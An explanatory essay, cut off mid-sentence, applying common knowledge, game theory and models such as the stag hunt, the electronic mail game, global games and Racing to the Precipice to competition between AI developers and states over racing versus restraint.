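# Common Knowledge of AI Capabilities and the Race Between Developers

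## What common knowledge is and why it can matter in a race

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows the fact, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. The difference is relevant to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable systems, and their governments are competing too. Each may know what frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day, including those not yet released) can do without knowing what the others know.

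Racing here means developing AI faster, and less safely, than a developer would if its rivals were not advancing. Restraint means slowing, pausing or stopping development that the developer could have continued. Companies publish test results and their executives warn of danger, but it is unclear whether this creates common knowledge, or whether common knowledge would encourage restraint or racing. If rivals all know that they all see a danger, they might find it easier to stop together, or they might conclude that everyone now has a reason to hurry.

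### From mutual to common knowledge

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. After one of them says it aloud, each student knows that the others know, and that the others know that she knows, though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. The remark has changed the students' higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe, including what those people believe about others' beliefs.

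People cannot think through an infinite list of such beliefs, and the philosopher David Lewis, who gave common knowledge its first full philosophical treatment in his 1969 book *Convention*, did not suppose that they do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his account, the list is a chain of implications, all generated by a few conditions. Everyone must have reason to believe that some state of affairs holds, such as that the remark was made in the classroom. That state of affairs must also give everyone reason to think the others believe it holds, and everyone must be able to infer the fact in question from it. Finally, people must reason alike from it and know that they do. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", since these conditions don't guarantee that the fact is true. If a company convinces all its rivals that it has a capability it lacks, the result is common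 belief, and the rivals may act on it just as they would if it were true.

Game theorists mostly use the mathematician Robert Aumann's version of common knowledge. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) observed that if two people are both present when something happens and see each other there, it becomes common knowledge between them. A public event is one that everyone sees and sees that everyone else sees.

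A fact E can be treated as the set of possible states of the world in which it holds. A lab's information divides the states into cells, and the lab cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. Lab A knows E in a given state if E holds throughout the cell containing that state. A(E) is the set of states in which lab A knows E, B(E) is the set in which lab B knows it, and M(E) is the set of states in both, where E is mutual knowledge. M(M(E)), or M²(E), is the set of states in which both labs know that both know E, and M³(E) is the next level up. E is common knowledge in any state that belongs to M(E), M²(E), M³(E) and every later set in the series. A public event is an E for which M(E) = E, which means it cannot happen without both labs knowing it. Applying M again still gives E, so a public event is common knowledge whenever it happens.

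Rivals are seldom certain of anything about each other, so *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with probability. An event E is common p-belief when both labs give E at least probability p, both give at least probability p to that being so, and so on. If N(E) is the set of states in which the first of these conditions holds, then E is common p-belief in the states that belong to N(E), N²(E), N³(E) and so on. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) showed that this is the same as common knowledge when p is 1 and every state has positive probability. When p is below 1, common p-belief requires more than a chain such as "A thinks it likely that B thinks it likely that A thinks it likely". Morris constructed cases in which every chain of that kind holds almost certainly but common p-belief holds in no state.

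### Two labs and four states

Let E be the fact that both labs have a dangerous model. Suppose everyone knows that lab A has one. The open questions are whether lab B has one too and, if so, who knows it does.

| State | Situation | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has a dangerous model, A has learned of it, and B has noticed that A knows | true |
| 2 | B has a dangerous model, A has learned of it, and B has not noticed | true |
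| 3 | B has a dangerous model and A has not learned of it | true |
| 4 | B has no dangerous model | false |

Lab A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, because it does not know whether B has noticed. It also cannot tell 3 from 4, because in both it does not know about B's model. Lab B cannot tell 2 from 3. So A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and B's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. The table below gives each step of the calculation, before and after someone both labs trust announces E to them together.

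| Set of states | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A(E): A knows E | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| B(E): B knows E | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| M(E): both know E | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| A knows M(E) | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| B knows M(E) | {1} | {1, 2, 3} |
| M²(E): both know that both know | {1} | {1, 2, 3} |
| A knows M²(E) | none | {1, 2, 3} |
| B knows M²(E) | {1} | {1, 2, 3} |
| M³(E): the third level | none | {1, 2, 3} |

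Before the announcement, E holds in states 1, 2 and 3 but not in state 4. A knows E only in states 1 and 2, because its other cell, {3, 4}, includes state 4. B knows E in states 1, 2 and 3, because E holds throughout its cells {1} and {2, 3}. Both labs therefore know E only in states 1 and 2. In both of those states, A knows that both labs know E, since the two states make up its cell {1, 2}. B knows this only in state 1, because in state 2 it cannot rule out state 3, where A does not know E. State 1 is therefore the only state where both labs know that both know E. But A cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, so it never knows that this second level of knowledge holds. In state 1, then, both labs know that both have a dangerous model, and both know that both know it, but A does not know that B knows that A knows it.

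The announcement rules out state 4. A's cells become {1, 2} and {3}, B's become {1} and {2, 3}, and E holds in every remaining state. Both labs therefore know E in all of {1, 2, 3}, both know that they both know it, and so on at every level.

Aumann has a quicker test. It starts from the true state and steps repeatedly to any state that one of the labs cannot distinguish from the current one. E is common knowledge exactly when no sequence of these steps reaches a state where E is false. In state 1, A cannot rule out 2; in 2, B cannot rule out 3; and in 3, A cannot rule out 4, where E is false. The announcement removes the last step by ruling out 4. Yet in state 1 both labs had already ruled out 3 and 4, since A was considering only 1 and 2, and B was sure of 1. The announcement mattered only because of what each lab might think the other was thinking.

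Without an announcement, the degree of common belief depends on how likely state 4 is relative to state 3. If they are equally likely, lab A gives E a probability of one-half when the state is in A's cell {3, 4}, and E is common ½-belief in states 1 to 3. If state 4 is only a ninth as likely as state 3, A's probability rises to 0.9 and E is common 0.9-belief in those states. Whether 0.9 is enough to change what anyone does depends on the payoffs.

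### A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose labs A and B must each choose between racing and holding back, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does best by doing whatever B does. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The outcomes where both labs hold back and where both race are stable, meaning neither lab gains by switching alone.

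Let q be the probability A assigns to B holding back. For A, holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Holding back is therefore better only when 4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3. A lab will still race if it thinks its rival is only somewhat more likely than not to hold back.

B makes the same calculation, so to estimate what B will do, A has to ask whether B thinks A is at least 2/3 likely to hold back. That depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and these higher-order beliefs have no natural stopping point. Common knowledge that both labs will hold back would end the regress, but common knowledge of the danger alone would not. Joint racing stays stable even when both labs know the whole table and know that they both know it.

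The result changes if a lab that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing then beats holding back by 1 when the rival holds back and by 2 when the rival races, so it is the better choice for every value of q. This is the prisoner's dilemma: both labs race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both held back. Because a lab's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does, it has no need to guess what the rival believes, and an announcement that changes only beliefs about beliefs won't change either lab's choice. This holds when the labs choose only once. If they choose repeatedly and can respond to racing by racing, today's choice affects tomorrow's, and beliefs about the rival matter again.

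### Which game is the AI race?

The familiar model of such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country arrives first, and arriving first is worth g more than arriving second. If both take the same path, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

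A country that accelerates against a baseline rival gains (½ − x)g in expectation but brings on the cost c. If the rival has already accelerated, the expected gain is the same and there is no added cost, because both countries bear c anyway. A country is therefore always better off accelerating when its rival does, and the type of game depends on whether (½ − x)g is larger than c. If it is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if g is 10 and x is 0.2, the gain is 3, so a cost of 2 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 4 gives a stag hunt.

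Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks", and they want the United States and China to be able to share information and verify each other's commitments. The recommendation is sensible, but it does not follow from their model, which assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. They leave differing perceptions to later work.

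*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues directly against the familiar answer. In its model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. Winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth −W, but with probability d the winner loses control of its AI, which harms everyone by a much larger amount D. Building alone is then worth (1 − d)W − dD, which is negative when d exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, neither side wants to build if the other doesn't. If the other side does build, building is still better than pausing, because it replaces certain defeat with an even contest. The game above the threshold is therefore a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

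The post was partly an answer to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence between AI powers cannot work unless the chance of doom is well over half. That figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The post also disputes a stronger argument from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out is too easy and too rewarding, and because each side would fear that others will do it. That fear alone can wreck an agreement in a stag hunt, and the post's author concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. A reader objected that decision-makers who expect superintelligence to save them from aging and death may set W very high, which raises the chance of doom needed to deter them. The post's author thought this might be true of the heads of AI companies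 but doubted that most people in government think that way.

The two models are more alike than their titles suggest. Each has a prisoner's dilemma on one side of a threshold and a stag hunt on the other, and neither measures which side the real world is on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a similar result from a more pessimistic starting point. It begins with a single-round dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and conditions for cooperation appear only once the model includes cumulative existential risks. The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repetition. Root finds that it intensifies competition, while in Abraham and colleagues' model repeated rounds can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and joint restraint brings greater benefits in the meantime.

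Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish party. If the danger were so great that a developer would do worse by racing even against a rival who raced, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and higher-order beliefs would again make no difference. They matter in the range between, where each developer would rather hold back if its rival does but race if its rival races.

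Whichever model one prefers, each lab acts on the payoffs as it sees them. A lab may see a stag hunt without knowing whether its rival does. In the table above, suppose lab A's payoff for racing alone is 3, but A suspects that B's is 5. A rival with a payoff of 5 will certainly race. If A thinks the chance of facing such a rival is more than one in three, q cannot reach 2/3 and A races too, however worried it is about the danger.

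### Capabilities, dangers, intentions and stopping decisions

In an AI race, at least four things could be common knowledge. The most visible is capability, meaning what each side's systems can do, including internal models that outsiders have not seen. In the RAND model, common knowledge of capability bears on x, the chance of winning from behind, and it may also change how large the prize looks. Either effect can move a pair of rivals across the threshold in either direction.

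Common knowledge of a test result brings with it common knowledge of whatever strictly follows from the result. How dangerous the model is does not strictly follow, although people often run capability and danger together, as in the phrase "dangerous model" in the four-state example. Common knowledge of danger therefore also depends on Lewis's condition that people reason alike and know that they do. Two labs that watch the same demonstration together may not meet this condition, since one may take the result as a warning and the other as evidence of a product it could sell.

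Aumann's main theorem is that two people who start from the same prior probabilities, and whose current estimates are common knowledge between them, must have the same estimate. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough. Aumann gives a four-state example in which one person's estimate is one-half and the other's is one-third, and they still differ even though each knows the other's number. If lab leaders openly disagree about the risk year after year, either they started from different priors, their real estimates are not common knowledge, or somebody is reasoning badly. The August 2026 post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and that Amodei and Altman both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The estimates the signatories act on may not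 be common knowledge, even though their signatures are.

Knowing a rival's intentions comes closer to what a player in a stag hunt needs. Trust, the probability a player assigns to a rival being willing to stop if the player also stops, is a belief about intentions, and it too can be mutual without being common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which each of four people will join a revolt if at least three of them take part. If they are arranged in a square and each knows only the willingness of their two neighbors, everyone knows that enough people are willing, but nobody revolts because nobody knows that the others know this too. If three of the four can all talk to one another, those three revolt. A group of labs that would each pause if enough others did could be stuck in the same way.

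Whether rivals can see that a lab has stopped depends on transparency, meaning how quickly and reliably they can observe each other's capabilities or decisions. A lab can announce a pause and keep training a model in-house, so a public announcement doesn't establish that the lab has paused. Abraham and colleagues point out that a threat to punish racing is empty if nobody can detect the racing. Seeing that a rival has stopped can also spare a lab from guessing the rival's intentions, since q is then 1. If racing alone is worth 3, the lab stops as well and gets 4, but if racing alone is worth 5, it does better by racing.

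## Models of coordination when common knowledge is incomplete

In the stag hunt between labs A and B, holding back is the better choice for a lab only if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will hold back too. When the payoffs are common knowledge, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and theory alone doesn't determine which to expect. Since the late 1980s, game theorists have shown that even a tiny departure from common knowledge can leave only one stable outcome, which may be the one both players like less.

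### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who have to coordinate although only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. To apply this to the labs, suppose frontier AI is either harmless or dangerous, with equal probability. If it is dangerous, the labs face the stag hunt from the previous section. If it is harmless, they face the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

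Only lab A finds out which is true. If AI is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's, which sends back a confirmation, which A's computer confirms in turn, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each lab then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides what to do. On average the computers send ten messages, counting the lost one, so each lab usually knows a good deal about what the other knows, but both still race.

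To see why, start with the case where AI is harmless, in which A certainly races. Now suppose B has received no message. Either AI is harmless (probability 0.5), or it is dangerous and A's first message got lost (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). B therefore thinks AI is ten times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. B races because it gains 2 by racing alongside A if AI is harmless, and could gain at most 1 by holding back if AI is dangerous.

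Next, suppose A knows that AI is dangerous, has sent one message and has heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given the silence, the chance that A's message got lost is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. In that case B has received nothing and is racing. The chance that B is holding back is therefore at most 0.47, well short of two-thirds, so A races.

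B also races if it has received A's first message but heard nothing since confirming it. There is a 0.53 chance that the confirmation got lost. In that case A has one unanswered message, and so A races. The same reasoning applies to A after two messages, then to B after two, and so on. However many confirmations get through, each lab's last message is unanswered, so each lab races for fear of being the only one to hold back.

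The problem remains even if the network is more reliable. If each message gets lost with probability ε, the chance that an unanswered message got lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one-half however small ε is. Sending fewer messages would work better. Suppose A's computer sends a single message and nobody expects a reply. A then believes there is a 0.9 chance that B received it, which is more than two-thirds, so A can hold back if it expects B to do so on receiving the message. If B receives the message, it knows that A is holding back and does the same. This arrangement fails with automatic confirmations because a missing reply becomes evidence that the message was lost.

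The breakdown also depends on the payoffs. If holding back required only a one-third chance that the rival would do the same, a probability of 0.47 would be enough, and labs could hold back after an unanswered message. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, shows that the breakdown also occurs with more realistic timing, and among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Coordination could fail in the same way if labs held a series of meetings that each included only some of them.

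### How much common belief is enough

Monderer and Samet's common p-belief shows that less than common knowledge can still be useful, despite what the electronic mail game might suggest. They proved that a fact is common p-belief if it follows from an event to which everyone gives at least probability p whenever it happens. In the version with a single message, the message's arrival is such an event for p = 0.9, because B is certain of it and A gives it 0.9. In the full game there is no such event for any p above 0.47, because someone always thinks it more likely than not that the exchange ended one message earlier. The players may therefore know of the danger to a depth of a thousand levels without it being common p-belief even for p = 0.5.

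For the labs, the critical value is two-thirds. If both face the stag hunt, and this is common p-belief for some p above two-thirds, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back. Each lab then assigns a probability above two-thirds to its rival being in the same position and therefore holding back. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out the general result, which covers any equilibrium where each player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The four-state example in the previous section produced common 0.9-belief or common ½-belief, depending on how likely the harmless state was. With these payoffs, common 0.9-belief is enough to guarantee an equilibrium in which both hold back, but common ½-belief is not.

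This makes restraint possible without making it certain, since joint racing is still an equilibrium too.

### Slightly different readings of the danger

Each lab probably has its own imperfect estimate of how dangerous AI is, rather than one lab knowing and the other waiting for a message. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games of this kind, in which each player observes the payoffs with slight noise.

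This version of the stag hunt subtracts a harm d from every payoff for racing. Lab A's payoffs are as follows, and Lab B's are symmetric.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 − d | 2 − d |

Suppose first that d is common knowledge. Joint restraint is stable if 4 ≥ 3 − d, that is, if d ≥ −1. (A negative harm is an extra benefit from racing.) Joint racing is stable if 2 − d ≥ 0, that is, if d ≤ 2. Whatever its rival does, a lab should race if d is below −1 and hold back if d is above 2. Between −1 and 2, both outcomes are equilibria.

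Suppose each lab sees only its own reading of d, which equals the true value plus a small random error, and has no other information about d. Its best estimate of d is its own reading, and it thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be higher as lower. Suppose also that both labs hold back when their reading is above some cutoff and race when it is below. A lab whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth ½ × 4 = 2 on average, and racing is worth ½(3 − d) + ½(2 − d) = 2.5 − d. The two are equal when d is 0.5, so that is the only possible cutoff.

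A stronger argument doesn't assume a cutoff. A lab that reads more than 2 holds back whatever it expects of its rival. A lab that reads slightly less than 2 sees nearly an even chance that its rival has read more than 2, so it holds back too. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this first step extends restraint to every reading above about 1.79. Labs can then count on restraint from a rival that reads more than 1.79, which extends restraint to readings above 1.63, then above 1.49, and eventually down to 0.5. Racing spreads upward from readings below −1 in the same way and also stops at 0.5.

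Suppose d is 0.4 and both labs observe it almost perfectly. Each is sure that joint restraint would yield 4 and joint racing only 1.6. If the errors are small enough, each is also nearly sure that the other is sure, and so on for as many levels as one likes. Both labs still race. Morris and Shin show that with this kind of information, it is never common p-belief that d exceeds any given number, for any p above one-half.

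But the effect can also favor restraint. When d is between 0.5 and 2, joint racing is one of two stable outcomes under common knowledge, but private readings eliminate it. Making the danger common knowledge could therefore help two labs facing a harm of 0.4, because they would otherwise race. If the harm were 1, the labs would already hold back, so making it common knowledge could only do damage.

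Van Damme and Carlsson proved the general result for games with two players and two actions. As the noise vanishes, players must choose the "risk-dominant" outcome. In a symmetric game like this one, that means each player chooses the best action against a rival who is equally likely to take either action. Morris and Shin stress that players don't need to reason through infinitely many levels of beliefs to do this. An AI lab that treats its rival's choice as a coin toss will arrive at the same cutoff. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people behave this way.

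The result requires some possible values of d to be extreme enough to settle a lab's choice regardless of its rival, since the reasoning starts from those values. It also requires the labs to have little public information. With more than two actions, the prediction is less robust. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2000) showed that there is still a single outcome as the noise vanishes, provided that each player's incentive to do more rises when others do more, but which outcome it is may depend on fine details of the noise.

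### Public reports and public errors

Suppose now that an institute publishes an estimate of d, which both labs see and know the other has seen. If the estimate is accurate enough compared with the labs' private readings, both outcomes can be equilibria again, as under common knowledge. To guarantee a single outcome under Morris and Shin's formula, the labs' private errors must be below about 0.28 when the public estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and below about 0.012 when that standard error is 0.1.

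Even when only one outcome survives, public news influences a lab more than its accuracy warrants, because the lab uses it to judge both the danger and what its rival is likely to do. Suppose the published estimate has an error of 0.5 and each lab's own reading has an error of 0.2. On accuracy alone, a change of 1 in the published estimate should affect a lab as much as a change of 0.16 in its own reading. For a borderline lab, when the published estimate and its own reading are both 0.5, the public change has the same effect as a change of 2.9 in its own reading, about eighteen times what accuracy would justify.

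An error in the published figure can therefore lead both labs to the wrong choice. Suppose the true harm is 1 and both labs privately read it as 1, but the institute publishes an estimate of 0. Weighting the two figures by their accuracy, each lab estimates the harm at 0.86. That would be well above the cutoff if the labs had only their private readings. But because its own reading is higher than the published figure, each lab expects its rival's reading to be closer to that figure. The cutoff rises to 1.36 and both labs race. If the institute had correctly published 1, the cutoff would have fallen below zero and both would have held back. An evaluator who wrongly clears a model in public could do more damage than one who makes the same mistake in a private letter to each lab.

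Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, examined the same tendency in a setting where people choose a number instead of one of two actions. Each person wants to be close to the truth, with weight 1 − r, and close to what others choose, with weight r. If the public signal has precision α (one divided by the variance of its error) and private signals have precision β, people give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)). With equally precise signals and r = ½, that weight is two-thirds, compared with one-half if they cared only about the truth. The extra weight is rational because each further level of guessing about others' guesses depends more on the public signal and less on private ones.

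Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion is that more accurate public information can make people worse off. By their formula, this requires private information to be more than 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)) times as precise as public information, and that ratio is never below 8. Svensson (2006), in a comment on *Social Value of Public Information*, called the model "actually pro-transparency, not con". The model also assumes that agreement has no social value, because one person's gain from matching the crowd is someone else's loss. But two labs that both hold back gain something real, so the conclusion about welfare is a weak argument against publishing AI evaluations. A better reason to take care over the accuracy of evaluations is that people overweight public information, although this also depends on their wanting to match each other. Morris and Shin found that people who want to do the opposite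 of others overweight their private information instead.

### Fear of a committed racer

In the models so far, the labs are unsure about a danger they share. In an arms race, a state may be more worried about what the other side wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's description of the resulting fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man wants to shoot, or because he thinks the man believes the burglar wants to. In Schelling's formal version, each side might attack by mistake after a false alarm. This gives each side a little more reason to strike, and realizing that the other side has followed the same reasoning adds a little more.

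The political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) instead studied mistrust of the other side's motives. In his model, some states are greedy and want war, while others seek only security, and a state's early decisions to arm can show which kind it is. With just two kinds of state, a few greedy ones don't do much harm. In the labs' stag hunt, more than one in three labs would have to be greedy to do much harm.

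Baliga and Sjöström found that far fewer can be enough when motives vary by degrees. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to arm. Suppose a state loses 10 if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and gains 0.1 if it alone arms. Each state also has its own cost of arming, which may reflect politics or conscience as well as money. This cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, and only the state itself knows it. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it arms when its own cost is below 0.1(1 − p) + 10p.

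States with costs below 0.1 arm whatever they expect their rival to do, and they make up 1.25 percent of possible rivals. That 1.25 percent chance of facing an armed rival leads any state with a cost below 0.22 to arm as well, which raises the share to 2.8 percent. The next steps raise it to 4.7 and then 7.1 percent, and after fourteen steps every possible state arms. An arms race is then certain, although both states would very likely have preferred to stay unarmed if the other did.

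To keep spreading, this contagion needs states that are only slightly more reluctant to arm than the last ones it reached. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every possible c, the share of states with a cost below c, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least c. This holds if costs are evenly spread, as in the example, but fails if low costs are rare. For instance, if the share of states with costs below c is (c/8)², and the advantage from arming alone is set so that 1.25 percent are again committed, there is an equilibrium in which only 1.7 percent arm.

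The arms race also depends on mutual mistrust. If one state's cost of arming becomes common knowledge and is not very low, there is an equilibrium in which that state stays unarmed and its rival does too, unless the rival is one of the few that would arm regardless. This is a good argument for openness about motives, but it doesn't support openness about weapons, because everything except the two states' costs is already common knowledge in the model.

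### When talk can help

The players might talk before they decide. Aumann objected in 1990 that talk is an unreliable guide in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself. A lab that intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it too would promise restraint.

Baliga and Sjöström found that an arms race can be prevented when states with a very low cost of arming say "Dove", along with the great majority, whose costs are high, and only those in between say "Hawk". They agree that the more obvious arrangement, in which peaceful states say "Dove" and tougher ones say "Hawk", cannot prevent an arms race.

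| Messages | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both say Hawk | Neither arms |
| One says Hawk, one says Dove | Both arm |
| Both say Dove | High-cost states stay unarmed; very low-cost states arm |

The toughest states say Dove because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. High-cost states say Dove to avoid an arms race, accepting a small risk of being cheated. The states in between care most about not being surprised by the rival's choice, and by saying Hawk, each learns exactly what the rival will do. Because saying Hawk identifies these states, the contagion cannot spread through them. A high-cost state that hears Dove is facing either another high-cost state or one of the few toughest ones. As the toughest states become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls toward zero.

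This is only one of several equilibria. In another, the states stay at peace only about half the time, and there is always one in which everyone ignores what is said. Talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side arms whatever it hears. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which is a strong assumption for a government and perhaps for a company whose staff and investors disagree about safety.

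### Why stronger weapons can make peace less stable

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, found that when two sides can do each other terrible damage, the threat of it always deters attack if the value of peace is common knowledge, but only sometimes if each side has its own slightly noisy estimate of that value. In their model, two groups decide in each period whether to attack, and any attack ends the peace for good. Let P be the value of lasting peace, F the payoff from striking first, W the payoff if both strike at once, and S the payoff from being struck while peaceful.

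With common knowledge, peace can last if P is at least F, so only the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbor matters. With noisy estimates and equally armed groups, peace can last only if P − F is greater than W − S. W − S measures the groups' fear of being attacked while peaceful, which now matters even when the noise is negligible and surprise attacks almost never happen. The labs' stag hunt meets the first condition, since 4 is more than 3, but not the second, since 4 − 3 is less than 2 − 0. Subtracting a harm d from both payoffs for racing changes the second condition to 1 + d > 2 − d, which gives the cutoff of 0.5 again.

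More weapons on both sides lower F, W and S, but not necessarily by the same amount. In the following example, peace is worth 4 throughout.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | P − F | W − S | Peace with noisy estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Medium | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Overwhelming | −9.8 | −9.9 | −10 | 13.8 | 0.1 | Yes |

With common knowledge, more powerful weapons always make peace safer, because P − F grows. With noisy estimates, the medium weapons lead to war, because they hurt the side that is struck first far more than the side that strikes. Overwhelming weapons restore peace because striking first no longer protects the attacker. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the peace between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons have fueled civil wars in Africa.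 An AI capability mainly useful for disabling an unprepared rival would resemble the medium weapons.

The effect of inequality between the two sides also depends on whether they have common knowledge. If they do, inequality always makes peace harder to keep, because the stronger side is more tempted to attack. When estimates are noisy, inequality can help keep the peace, because the strong side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weak side has little to gain from launching one. This requires that the weaker side can still seriously harm an attacker. In related work on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that one country's defenses can make peace less stable by limiting the other's ability to retaliate.

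Peace can survive under these conditions but is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides attack at once. The model also takes weapons stocks and the payoffs from war as given, and it leaves out bargaining.

Within those limits, the model points to a remedy that would not show up in a model with common knowledge. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a promise of outside intervention, even if it comes late, can support peace by reducing the losses of a side that is attacked first. For the labs, suppose that someone compensates a lab that holds back while its rival races, so that it gets 1 instead of 0. With common knowledge, this doesn't affect whether joint restraint is stable, because a lab whose rival holds back still gets 4 from holding back and 3 from racing. But a lab that is unsure of its rival would now do better to hold back if it thought the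 chance of its rival holding back was more than one-half, instead of more than two-thirds.

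## Models of what revealing a capability does to a rival

The labs in the previous section were unsure how dangerous AI was or what their rival wanted. They may also be unsure how advanced the rival's systems are, and a disclosure, a leak or a spy can reduce that uncertainty. In the simplest models of the effects, capabilities are either known or unknown from the start. In other models, a developer chooses what to reveal, knowing that its rival will draw conclusions from the choice.

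### When capabilities become public

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Its score is x − s, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

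A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams' capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind as long as es is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times out of four.

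If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, and only weak teams take large risks. If the teams don't even know their own capability, both choose μ/(2e), again up to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both public |
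|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public information is the most dangerous condition in the first two rows, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Serious risk requires both teams to be weak when capabilities are private, but only requires them to be close in capability when capabilities are public. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ.

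Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other and themselves. They also point out an exception, shown in the last row. Making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this condition, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is hard to preserve because developers learn how capable they are by building systems.

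### How decisive a small lead is

In that model the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If labs A and B have scores kA and kB, the probability that A wins is

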